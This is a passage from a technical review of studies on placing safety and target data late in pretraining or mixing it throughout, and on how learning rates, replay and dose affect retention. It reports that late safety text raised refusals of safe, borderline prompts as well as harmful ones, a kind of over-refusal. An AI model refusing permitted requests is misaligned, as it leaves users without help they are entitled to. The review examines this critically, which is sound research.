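The learning rate in the last stage was 7.45 × 10⁻⁵, about a fifth of the model's normal pretraining rate. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated study that resumed OLMo 2 1B from a later checkpoint, reports that the original run's rate was about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The last stage's rate was also 3.7 times the SFT rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and about 150 times the DPO rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lu and colleagues list one rate for the stage and no schedule, so it is unclear whether the rate fell towards zero, as in annealing.

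The drop from the pretraining learning rate applied to all six models, so it can't explain the differences between them. But with the lower rate, the stage resembled a short continued pretraining run on a single source rather than simply the next 500 million tokens of pretraining. Its updates were smaller than those in pretraining and larger than those in SFT.

The learning rates also help explain why the protection survived SFT but not more web text. If an SFT example has a few hundred tokens, 100,000 examples total a few tens of millions of tokens, a tenth or less of the 500 million tokens of web text. The model also trained on the web text at almost four times the learning rate. The protection may have survived SFT because SFT involved less training, rather than because late pretraining stores information in a way that fine-tuning can't change. A direct test would train the safety-last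 model on web text for as many updates as SFT, at the SFT learning rate.

The result shows that text in the last stage of base-model training can have an effect that SFT doesn't erase and that tests after SFT don't reveal. Many studies of placement end at SFT or soon after, so they could miss such an effect. The result also supports one version of the hopeful account, in which late text prepares a model to keep what fine-tuning teaches it.

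However, a deep change to the model should not disappear after another 500 million tokens of ordinary text, about 1% of what the model had already seen. The order control fits the sceptic's view that the most recent training has the most influence, whatever stage it belongs to. Recency may also explain why the very-end model did better than the midtraining-only model in the placement study.

Lu and colleagues did not try placing the same safety text in SFT, or between SFT and DPO. Either placement would have come later in training and might have protected refusals as well or better. The experiment shows that what comes last before fine-tuning matters, but not that safety text works better there than in fine-tuning itself.

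### What kind of refusal remained

A model that refuses more after DPO is not necessarily safer. In the main experiment, the safety model also refused more prompts from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline requests that models often refuse by mistake. In a separate run that measured protection on five benchmarks, the safety model kept 13.5 points more refusal than the web model on these prompts and 11.3 points more on the toxic prompts from the same benchmark. Lu and colleagues report an average protection of 9.3 points in this run, which counts the extra refusals on OR-Bench-Hard as a benefit. Without OR-Bench-Hard, the average is 8.3 points.

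The safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse more than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Pythia is a partial exception, since its web and safety versions each refused about 38% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. The safety text also lowered the OLMo model's average score on four tests of general ability by 0.9 points.

WildGuard, a classifier that detects both refusals and harmful replies, confirmed the difference in refusals but found at most a weak difference in harmfulness. This may be because a model this weak can rarely give useful help with a harmful request, even when it doesn't refuse.

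The detection method also limits what we can conclude about depth. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. WildGuard's classifications largely matched this count, but shallow alignment also produces refusals at the start of a reply. The late text made such refusals last longer, but this does not show that they became deeper in the token-by-token sense that Qi and colleagues measured. Probing the internal direction associated with refusal did not clearly separate the two models, and results on tests of sycophancy and personal values changed with the scoring method.

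### How the effect depends on earlier training

The protection shrank when the researchers started from checkpoints with more pretraining. They describe this in terms of relative dose, the number of tokens in the last stage divided by the number before it.

| Pretraining before the last stage | Relative dose of 500 million tokens | Average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
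| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

These averages use the full sets of prompts, including those that overlap with the safety text, so the first average is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above. In a second test, Lu and colleagues kept the 49-billion-token checkpoint and shortened the last stage. A last stage of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but one of 5 million had almost no effect.

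Relative dose could explain both patterns, but other explanations are possible. The second test also reduced the absolute amount of safety text, so the model would probably learn less from it. In the first test, the middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds, so the true value could be zero or as high as the value at 49 billion tokens.

The figure for 4 trillion tokens has a different problem. The mature model could have lost little refusal between SFT and DPO, so the safety text had little loss to prevent. After DPO, its web version refused 99.7%, 70.9% and 84.7% of requests on the three benchmarks, an average of 85.1%. Even if it had refused everything after SFT, it could have lost only about 15 points, compared with 32 for the web model in the main experiment. To provide 9 points of protection, the safety text would have had to prevent well over half of that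 loss. The safety version refused no more than the web version after DPO, so there is no sign of a benefit, but the decline in protection exaggerates how much weaker the effect of the late text had become.

Late documents can have a large effect even when they are a small share of the training data. The 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added at the end were about 0.09% of the tokens before them, yet they cut misaligned choices after post-training by more than half. The decline therefore may not support Ji and colleagues' elasticity argument, which also gives an important role to the ratio between pretraining and alignment data. However, Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched the test, and post-training did little to oppose them, whereas Lu and colleagues measured whether a different behaviour survived training that was eroding it.

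### Production-sized runs

If relative dose is the right measure, the protective dose would be hard to reach. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B* lists 4 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. A dose of 1% of pretraining would be 40 billion tokens, which is four-fifths of midtraining and more than 180 passes through the safety corpus that Lu and colleagues used. A dose of 0.1% would be 4 billion tokens, which a developer could generate synthetically, but the evidence for protection at that level is weak.

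The order control raises a further difficulty because midtraining is not always the last stage before SFT. After midtraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model of Ettinger and colleagues went through a long-context stage of another 50 billion tokens, 100 times the amount that removed the protection in the order control. A developer who wanted this protection would probably have to continue the safety text through the long-context stage or add it afterwards.

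Erosion does occur in released models, though on a smaller scale. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found that DPO made unsafe answers more common. On AILuminate, a set of hazardous prompts, the assistant without a separate thinking phase gave unsafe answers to 4.8% of prompts after SFT and 9.8% at the end of post-training. On SORRY-Bench, a similar set, the rates were 3.0% and 3.9%. Even a late stage that prevented all of this erosion would lower the rate of unsafe answers by only a few percentage points.

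Developers may also be able to remove the cause directly. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire, found that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but often complied with them after DPO. This happened when the requests included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Without one, the model refused both before and after DPO. The researchers traced the change to preference pairs in which the higher-rated reply complied with a harmful request and the lower-rated one refused. Removing the 30,000 most suspect pairs, out of 378,000, reduced harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the ratings in those pairs reduced them by 78% but slightly reduced the model's mathematics performance.

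Zhao and colleagues provide the most direct counterexample to a strict minimum on the amount of data relative to pretraining. They trained finished Qwen3 base models on about 200 million tokens of mixed safety and general data, which would be 0.005% of even a 4-trillion-token pretraining run. Before any SFT, the average success rate of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. This improvement largely survived SFT on general data and held up fairly well under GRPO without safety rewards.

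Their result doesn't show that timing was responsible, because the data taught safe replies directly. One part was structured documents, and the other was requests, reasoning and answers in the model's chat format, including refusals. The second part is close to SFT data with the loss computed on every token. Teaching refusals directly may be why this data worked at a much smaller relative dose than Lu and colleagues' late text, which had to protect refusals that the model learned afterwards.

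## Mixing target data into pretraining: retention and a theory of why it lasts

In the order control by Lu and colleagues, the last text before fine-tuning had the most influence. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that models kept a skill better when some of its training data was spread through the whole of pretraining, even when the total amount of data was the same. This is the strongest evidence that early exposure has an effect that late training can't produce, and they also offer a mathematical explanation.

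### Three stages and a mixing fraction

Each model was trained first on C4, a large collection of web pages, then on a smaller target corpus, and finally on unrelated data that made it forget some of the target. The target was either MusicPile, which contains written-out tunes and text about music, or FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. The unrelated data was chemistry texts or FLAN for models trained on MusicPile, and chemistry texts or music for models trained on FLAN.

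Most experiments used models with 135 million parameters. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an undergraduate thesis on the same experiments, reports that these models were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The larger models had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

The mixing fraction λ is the share of the target corpus that the model also sees during pretraining, not the target's share of the pretraining data. With a target corpus of 300 million tokens and λ = 1, target text made up about 3% of the pretraining data for the smaller models and 1.5% for the larger ones.

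Feng and colleagues measured three losses on held-out text:

- the immediate loss on the target, after the second stage
- the retained loss on the target, after the last stage
- the fine-tuning loss on the new data, after the last stage

They also tracked the loss on web text, to see how much general ability the model kept.

### Equal at first, different later

The first experiment varied λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with music corpora of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. The second stage continued until the loss on held-out music stopped improving. Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on chemistry with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

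The immediate loss hardly changed with λ, but the retained loss fell steadily as λ rose, for all three corpus sizes. The results appear only as curves, with losses between about 1.4 and 2.2. A drop of 0.1 means the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. As with the late safety text in the previous section, a test before the last stage would not have shown the difference.

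However, models with a higher λ had seen more music in total, so the second experiment fixed the total at one pass through the corpus. A fraction λ of the music went into pretraining and the rest into the second stage. All the music came after pretraining when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 it was all in pretraining and the model went straight on to chemistry.

Moving music into pretraining now made the immediate loss worse, but it still improved the retained loss. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best allocation lies between the extremes. The thesis also reports that retention improved consistently as λ rose, which would make λ = 1 best for retention alone. The intermediate optimum may therefore reflect a balance between learning the target well and retaining it. *Resistance to Forgetting* describes earlier runs that used web text as the last stage. In those runs, a 3–4% share of music in pretraining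 also strongly reduced forgetting, but an even split between the two stages usually gave the best immediate performance.

For music, the second stage is next-token training on documents straight after pretraining. The λ = 0 condition is therefore closer to end-of-run placement than to SFT on dialogues, and λ = 1 is interleaved placement. Content, format, loss and quantity are the same in both. The λ = 0 models retained the least, even though they saw the music last before chemistry and recency should have favoured them.

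Besides coming later, the second stage had its own learning rate schedule and contained no web text. The experiment therefore shows that the effects of diluted exposure during pretraining lasted longer than those of concentrated exposure afterwards, but not whether the timing, the dilution or the learning rate was responsible.

### Other settings, replay and dropout

Because a different learning rate in the second stage might have preserved the skill just as well, Feng and colleagues tried many learning rates and batch sizes, fine-tuned every resulting model at several learning rates, and compared the best trade-offs between retained loss and fine-tuning loss. At 135 million parameters, interleaving improved the trade-off in all four combinations of target and final data.

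At 1 billion parameters, interleaving again helped with music. The two tests closest to ordinary post-training gave different results. When the target was FLAN and the last stage was chemistry, interleaving made no noticeable difference to this trade-off, although models kept more of their ability on web text for a given retained loss. When the target was the SFT data of Tülu 3, an open recipe that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and the last stage was music, interleaving helped.

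The researchers also changed the second stage by adding replay, with web text as 1% of the mix, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part. At 135 million parameters, both improved results when added to interleaving. Without interleaving, both still helped, but less than interleaving did.

At 1 billion parameters, dropout still improved retention, although it often made the model somewhat worse on web text. Replay alone, at 1% or 10%, had little effect on the target, but combining it with dropout and interleaving gave the best results overall. Kotha and Liang likewise found that replay mattered less once a model had seen some target data in pretraining.

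To look for the same pattern in a larger model, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the public SFT version of OLMo 2 7B on 52 million tokens of chemistry, then checked how well it still predicted the answers in 50,000 of its SFT examples. The model forgot least on familiar examples, meaning those the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT model had predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, though, and the model may have forgotten familiar examples less because they are simpler or more like ordinary text.

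### How features grow in a linear network

Feng and colleagues explain retention with a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. Under their assumptions the network splits into separate features, each with one weight in each layer. Let $a$ and $b$ be these weights and $s = ab$ the feature's strength. If the data calls for strength $\sigma$ and the feature's input has variance $v$, the loss for this feature is $\tfrac{1}{2}v(s-\sigma)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

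$$\frac{da}{dt} = v\,b\,(\sigma - s), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = v\,a\,(\sigma - s)$$

and, if the two weights start out equal,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2v\,s\,(\sigma - s)$$

The current strength $s$ appears on the right, so a weak feature grows slowly at first. From a tiny starting value $s_0$, it reaches half its final strength after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln(\sigma/s_0)}{2v\sigma}$$

Features with a large $v\sigma$ therefore appear first. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien prove a general version of this in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019). The result requires weights that start near zero and does not hold for a single-layer network.

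By the same equation, a feature at exactly zero never grows, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight. A feature also stays unchanged as long as the training data does not activate it, since $v$ is then zero.

Some features in the model are shared by all three stages, but the target corpus requires a different strength than web text or the final data. Specialised features respond only to the target corpus. Pretraining on web text alone leaves a specialised feature where it started, because $v = 0$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data comes from the target corpus, which requires strength $\beta$, the feature initially grows at rate $2\alpha\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, even a small $\alpha$ lets the feature appear before pretraining ends.

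In the second stage, a model that has the specialised feature can use it to fit the target, while a model without it can fit the target only by changing shared features. The last stage then changes the shared features again, which erases what the model had learned about the target through them. The last stage doesn't activate the specialised feature, so that feature stays unchanged. Feng and colleagues derive from this that the model with interleaved data forgets less.

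### A two-feature example

This numerical example is simpler than their model but shows the mechanism. A network's output is the sum of a shared feature $g$ and a specialised feature $m$. On web text and chemistry, only $g$ is active, and the correct output is 1. On music, both are active, and the correct output is 4. Both features start at 0.001, and pretraining lasts 100 units of time.

Web text holds $g$ close to 1, which leaves an error of about 3 on music for $m$ to correct. If $\rho$ is the share of web text and $\tau$ the amount of music seen so far, $m$ grows as

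$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = 2\rho\,m\,(3 - m)$$

| Share of music in pretraining | Specialised feature at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.34 |
| 2% | 2.93 |
| 3% | 3.00 |

Between 1% and 2%, the feature passes the threshold and approaches its full strength. The next table shows the first and last of these models as they train on music alone and then on chemistry alone. The error is the squared difference between 4 and the model's output on music.

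| Stage completed | No music in pretraining | 3% music in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $g=1$, $m≈0$, error 9 | $g=1$, $m=3$, error 0 |
| Music | $g=4$, $m≈0$, error 0 | $g=1$, $m=3$, error 0 |
| Chemistry | $g=1$, $m≈0$, error 9 | $g=1$, $m=3$, error 0 |

After the music stage, the two models perform equally well, as in the first experiment by Feng and colleagues. After the chemistry stage, one model has forgotten everything, while the other has retained it all.

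The model without early music fails in this way even if its specialised feature starts slightly above zero. When it trains on music alone, both features grow by the same factor, so $g$ rises from 1 to 4 and $m$ only from 0.001 to 0.004. The shared feature corrects the whole error before the specialised one can develop.

The specialised feature grows because web text alongside the music keeps the shared feature in place, not because the music comes early. The 3% model saw 3 units of music. Suppose a developer gives the other model the same 3 units after pretraining, at the same learning rate. With no web text, $m$ reaches 0.004. With 10% web text it reaches about 0.02, with 50% about 2.4, and with 97% it reaches 3.00, the same as in the model that had music from the start.

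In this example, late placement works as well as interleaving if the target data is mixed with the same proportion of ordinary text, as it often is in midtraining. The small replay fractions common in fine-tuning do very little, which fits the weak effect of replay at 1 billion parameters. At a tenth of the learning rate, 3 units of music have the effect of 0.3, and $m$ stays below 0.01 even with 97% web text.

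### Problems with the theory

In the published model, every feature has its own target value, so a specialised feature can't take over work from a shared one. Feng and colleagues instead assume that interleaved pretraining learns the specialised features before the changeable shared ones and stops before learning the latter. If $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ are the strengths that web text and the target corpus call for in such a shared feature, this requires

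$$\alpha\beta > (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\sigma_{\text{post}}$$

For a shared feature with strengths 1 and 2, and a target share of 3%, the theorem requires $\beta$ to exceed 34. It therefore applies only when the target has very strong specialised features or its share is much larger than in the experiments.

The paper's formal assumptions also contradict each other. One is that $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ exceeds $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ by more than a constant $c$, and another is that $\beta$ is less than $c/2$. Together they imply $\sigma_{\text{post}} > 2\beta$, so the right side of the inequality is more than twice the left. Dropping the restriction on $\beta$ would repair the theorem, since the conclusion about forgetting doesn't need it. The thesis doesn't include this restriction.

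Real networks are not linear, and their features don't start at exactly zero. Even in linear networks, whether features are learned one after another depends on the starting weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes features that grow from near zero in jumps, and *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives a case in which features do not appear one after another. Feng calls the theory a mechanistic illustration rather than a proof about modern language models.

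Mixing can also push a network towards shared features. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the preceding examples. Some models were trained on an even mix of the two tasks throughout, while others started with a 90:10 mix that gradually moved to 50:50. All 100 models with the changing mix learned both tasks, compared with 22 of 100 with the even mix.

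The researchers then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one of the tasks. Models trained on the even mix began to refuse the other task as well, while those trained on the changing mix rarely did. This difference arose because the even mix had led the network to use one pathway for both tasks. When the researchers disabled attention in the second layer, the evenly mixed models' accuracy fell to 51.9% and 42.9% on the two tasks. Models trained on the changing mix fell to 2.1% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99.1% on copying the last.

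A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues used artificial sentences that followed or broke a set of rules. The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining in one version and stayed at 40% in the other. After fine-tuning on correct sentences only, both groups of models wrote correct sentences when generating freely. But when a prompt specifically triggered a rule, the models that had started with mostly correct sentences broke it less often.

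These networks are tiny, and a 50:50 mix of conflicting tasks is very different from adding 3% music to web text. But the results show that training on two kinds of data together does not guarantee separate features, and that a model can behave well in ordinary use even when its underlying rule-following is less reliable.

### The finetuner's fallacy

Feng cites an earlier study by Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, which shows a different benefit of early exposure. Baek and colleagues asked whether a company with a small specialised data set should save it for fine-tuning or also include it in pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from a 300-million-token corpus of music, mathematical proofs or chemistry. At 5%, the model went through the corpus about 33 times. They then fine-tuned each model on the same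 corpus until its test loss stopped improving.

The table compares models whose pretraining data included the corpus with models that were only fine-tuned on it. The last column shows the share of the gap closed between the smaller model and a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Corpus | Reduction in test loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to larger model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
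| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The smaller model overtook the larger one on proofs. Models with early exposure also forgot less of the general text during fine-tuning. Replaying 10% or 20% general text during fine-tuning did not close the gap on music.

Baek and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. A model that trains on nothing but a small corpus soon begins to memorise it. General text in the same batches slows this down, so the model can learn from many more repetitions. They model the test loss after $T$ tokens of pretraining as

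$$L_{\text{test}} = A\,T^{-p} + C + B\,T^{q}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are positive. The first two terms describe the falling training loss, and the last describes the growing gap between training and test loss. The constants, apart from $A$, depend on the corpus's share of the data. A larger share speeds up learning but also overfitting, so the best share falls as pretraining gets longer. For music, the formula correctly predicted that a 2% share would overtake 5% after about 280 billion tokens.

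They advise developers to add specialised data as early as possible, but in their own results late exposure worked better for a music corpus of only 30 million tokens. They took a model trained on 180 billion tokens of general text and trained it on another 20 billion tokens, 1% of which were music. After fine-tuning, it beat the models that had seen music from the start.

The late model was trained on about 200 million music tokens, or nearly seven passes through the corpus, the same amount as in the lightest early mixture (0.1% of 200 billion tokens). The learning rate schedule was designed for 2 trillion tokens and had barely begun to fall by 200 billion, so if the continuation kept to it, the learning rate was also nearly the same for both. This is therefore one of the cleaner tests of position, and it favours placing the data in the last tenth of the run. However, it covers only one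 corpus and measures performance after fine-tuning on music, so it doesn't test whether the skill survives training on something else.

### Early exposure and continued exposure

Feng and colleagues call their method early exposure, but the target data continued throughout pretraining. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tests early and continued exposure separately. Models that trained on computer code or artificial sequences only during the first 5% of their compute lost the ability to predict this data as soon as ordinary text began. Models that had the same data as 5% of every batch kept the ability and continued to improve.

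*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) gives better evidence that early training can matter. Models trained on an abstract task before any language answered questions better after fine-tuning. The same training helped less when placed in the middle of language pretraining, and gave no average gain when placed after it, even at the best learning rate tested. But the study measured how early training helped a model learn something else, not whether the model retained the abstract task. An early alignment document could have a similar effect if it changed how the model interpreted everything it read afterwards, and late placement could not reproduce that effect.

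*Physics of Language Models* (2026) recommends interleaving simple reasoning examples with other data well before the first trillion tokens. It found that fine-tuning could not add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. The paper says long continued pretraining can teach these skills, so the limit applies only to late training that is short.

### From music to values

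Music notation is a good candidate for a specialised feature because it is rare in web text. Alignment is a weaker candidate because ordinary web text already contains moral arguments, advice and stories about AI systems. Baek and colleagues tested how such overlap affects the benefit of early exposure by training small models to translate English into Japanese. When they raised the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining from 0.1% to 10%, the gain from adding translations early fell from about 5% to 2%. Early alignment documents may therefore add less than early music data, because the model learns much of their content from ordinary web text.

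The theory also predicts protection only if later training leaves the specialised feature inactive. Chemistry texts seldom involve music, but almost any fine-tuning on conversations involves the assistant's character. If the assistant's values depend on features that are active in every conversation, later training can change those values regardless of when the model first learned them. Feng notes that the experiments did not cover closely related or conflicting data. The fairness charter described earlier was a case of conflicting data, and a few contradictory fine-tuning examples largely overrode it.

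Sam and colleagues' linear probes give some evidence that early safety data leaves a trace in the model's internal representations, though mainly when the data contained warning tags. The experiments on music, chemistry and instructions measured only how well a model predicts text, so they can't show whether a disposition would last.

The missing experiment would spread target data over all of pretraining in one run, mix the same data with ordinary text near the end of pretraining in another, and then fine-tune both models on unrelated data. Feng and colleagues came closest when they added web text to the second stage, but web text made up at most 10% of the mix. The learning rate schedule would need as much care as the mixture, since *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* shows that changing it can reverse the ranking of data schedules.

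Late training can also make a model more resistant to forgetting without changing where the data is placed. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports giving an existing OLMo 2 1B checkpoint a short midtraining phase with an optimiser that favours weights where small changes do little harm. After further training on mathematics, the model forgot 31% less of what it had learned in pretraining. This protected general knowledge rather than a newly taught disposition.

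## Learning rate, replay and timing: what separates midtraining from fine-tuning

In the two-feature example of the previous section, music learned after pretraining lasted as well as music mixed in from the start, as long as the late stage contained enough web text and kept a high learning rate. If real models behave the same way, the benefits of midtraining come from these settings, and a developer could use them in fine-tuning too. Several studies vary these settings, but they use code, mathematics and general instructions instead of alignment data.

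### Mixing compared with a complete switch

Liu and colleagues compared midtraining with continued pretraining on specialised data alone. They trained Pythia models on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text. In the midtraining runs, either code made up 20% of the data after the first 12.6 billion tokens, or mathematics made up 12% after about 42 billion. In the continued pretraining runs, the data switched entirely to code after 83 billion tokens or to mathematics after 105 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on Python code or school mathematics and measured forgetting by the model's loss on web text after fine-tuning.

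The table gives the losses after fine-tuning for models with 160 million parameters. Lower is better.

| Before fine-tuning | Code | Web text, after code | Mathematics | Web text, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Midtraining mix | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Complete switch | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

The mix did best in every column, and the complete switch left the model worse at web text than if it had never seen the specialised data. At 70 million parameters, the mix again did best on code and mathematics, but the results for forgetting were less clear. Mixing in mathematics did not reduce forgetting, and switching completely to code left the model slightly better at web text than training on web text alone.

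Liu and colleagues explain the reduced forgetting with an upper bound. If fine-tuning takes small steps at learning rate $\eta$, the rise in web text loss is at most

$$-\eta \sum_k \langle \nabla J_P(\theta_k), \nabla J_T(\theta_k)\rangle + L\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^*\big)$$

where $J_P$ is the loss on web text, $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning task, $J_T^*$ its lowest possible value and $L$ a limit on how sharply $J_P$ curves. The sum measures how far the two tasks pull the weights in the same direction. The last term measures how much the model still has to learn, and midtraining shrinks it by starting fine-tuning closer to the target. A lower upper bound does not guarantee less forgetting, but it gives a plausible reason for it.

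The runs introduced the specialised data at different times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The researchers chose the starting points to avoid repeating data. The complete switch did worse even though it gave the model about 45 billion tokens of code, compared with 23 billion for the mix, so a shortage of code can't explain the result.

 The learning rate can. All runs followed one cosine schedule, which fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, so later tokens had less influence on the weights. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* measures this influence as

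$$R = \int \gamma(t)\,\eta(t)\,dt$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is the specialised data's share of the batch at time $t$ and $\eta(t)$ the learning rate. With the published settings, $R$ is about twice as large for the code mix as for the complete switch to code, and more than four times as large for mathematics. The models that mixed may simply have learned more from their specialised data.

### The plasticity window

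In another experiment with the two smaller model sizes, Liu and colleagues varied when code entered training (after 12 to 105 billion tokens) and its share of the data (10% to 80%). An 80% share gave the lowest loss on code when code entered early, but did substantially worse than 10% when code entered at 105 billion tokens. Raising the share did not make up for a later start. Results were worse with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and worse still with 30% starting at 84 billion.

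The proposed explanation is a plasticity window, a period when the model's representations can still adapt to a new kind of data. If such a window exists, alignment documents added in the last few percent of training may come too late, and concentrating them would make them even less effective.

A falling learning rate could produce much of the same pattern. Between the 10% run and the 30% run, the number of code tokens rose from about 9 to 13 billion, but $R$ fell by half. The paper's own analysis does not separate the two explanations. It writes each midtraining update as

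$$\varphi_{u+1} = \varphi_u - \alpha\, s(t+u)\, g_u$$

where $\varphi$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $s$ for a factor between 0 and 1 that never rises during training. The factor represents lost plasticity, but a decaying learning rate has exactly the same form.

A low learning rate explains why code added late in training teaches the model little, but not why adding more of it would do harm. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) offers a possible reason. The model's developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training under two learning rate schedules. The extra curated data gave the best score of the four runs with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, but with a cosine schedule it scored slightly below the run without it. They conjecture that a model needs time to adapt after its data changes, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too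 low for this. The data changed at the same point in training under both schedules, so timing alone can't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues also compared internal representations, using a similarity score for two models' activations on the same text. The final layer of a midtrained model changed less during fine-tuning on code than that of an ordinary model, but the two models were very similar afterward. This suggests that midtraining reduces how much the model changes during fine-tuning more than it affects the resulting model.

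### Holding the amount fixed and changing the schedule

The October 2026 study that defines $R$ tests the role of the learning rate more directly. Its main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The researchers trained it on another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematics. They either saved the mathematics for an unmixed block at the end or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

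The experiment covered the last tenth of training. When the learning rate fell throughout, mixing in the mathematics data early gave a lower loss on mathematics. When the rate stayed constant, an unmixed block of mathematics at the end gave the lowest loss. This reversal appeared with three different amounts of mathematics and in a second model with a different architecture. The experiment does not rule out an earlier plasticity window, but a developer who adds alignment text near the end is working within that last tenth.

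The best schedules kept the learning rate high after mathematics was introduced and lowered it only near the end. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay lasted for 10% to 40% of the period in which the model saw mathematics. This suggests that developers who want a model to learn alignment documents well should introduce them before the learning rate starts to fall.

### What replay adds to fine-tuning

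Kotha and Liang separated the effect of mixing from that of the training schedule. They trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens of target data, which could be repeated many times. The target data was code, mathematics or instructions with answers. The fine-tuning runs reset the optimiser and schedule, while the midtraining runs used one warmup-stable-decay schedule throughout. Both baselines put all the target data at the end, without replay.

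Improvements are expressed as data efficiency, where a value of 2 means the comparison method would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.

| Change | Code | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay added to fine-tuning | 1.09 | 1.49 | 1.87 |
| Midtraining instead of fine-tuning, both without replay | 9.92 | 6.37 | 2.77 |
| Replay added to midtraining | 1.53 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
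| Replay and some early target data added to midtraining | 1.53 | 2.49 | 4.80 |

Midtraining had a large advantage over fine-tuning even though both used the same text in the same position, without mixing in other data. Kotha and Liang attribute this to keeping the optimiser state and not raising the learning rate again. Their midtraining runs also used a higher peak learning rate in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the schedule mattered most. They recommend that developers release checkpoints from before the final learning rate decay, because fine-tuning from them could give some of the same benefit.

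On a logarithmic scale, adding replay to fine-tuning closed about 4% of the gap with midtraining for code, 22% for mathematics and 61% for instructions. Instruction data is the most similar of the three to ordinary alignment data, so mixing may explain more of the gap for alignment data than it does for code or mathematics.

Their explanation is that replay smooths the sudden change of data that causes a spike in loss, and reduces overfitting to a small target set. Replay also worked in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding general instructions to training on web navigation raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points, and adding general text to training on Basque raised question-answering accuracy by 2 points.

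Including target data early helped further with mathematics and instructions but not with code. Both replay and early target data reduced forgetting of web text, which is consistent with the three-stage experiments by Feng and colleagues. But Kotha and Liang measured the target loss immediately after training, so their results don't show whether the new skill would last through another stage of training.

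### How the fine-tuning rate affects forgetting

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on conversations, using a range of constant learning rates. They compared the models at equal training loss, so that each had fitted the new data equally well. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had moved further from the base model's.

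To measure this movement, the researchers found the main directions in which each model's activations vary and computed the average angle between the two sets. In individual updates, doubling the step size roughly doubled the change in angle but less than doubled the fall in loss. Larger steps therefore cause more feature drift for each unit of improvement.

This argument is incomplete because it compares single steps from the same point. In a one-dimensional valley, one large step and several small ones cover the same distance to reach the same loss. Large steps travel farther mainly when they overshoot, which happens more easily where the loss has high curvature, called sharpness. Plain gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness stays below about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so lowering the rate allows the model to settle in a sharper region.

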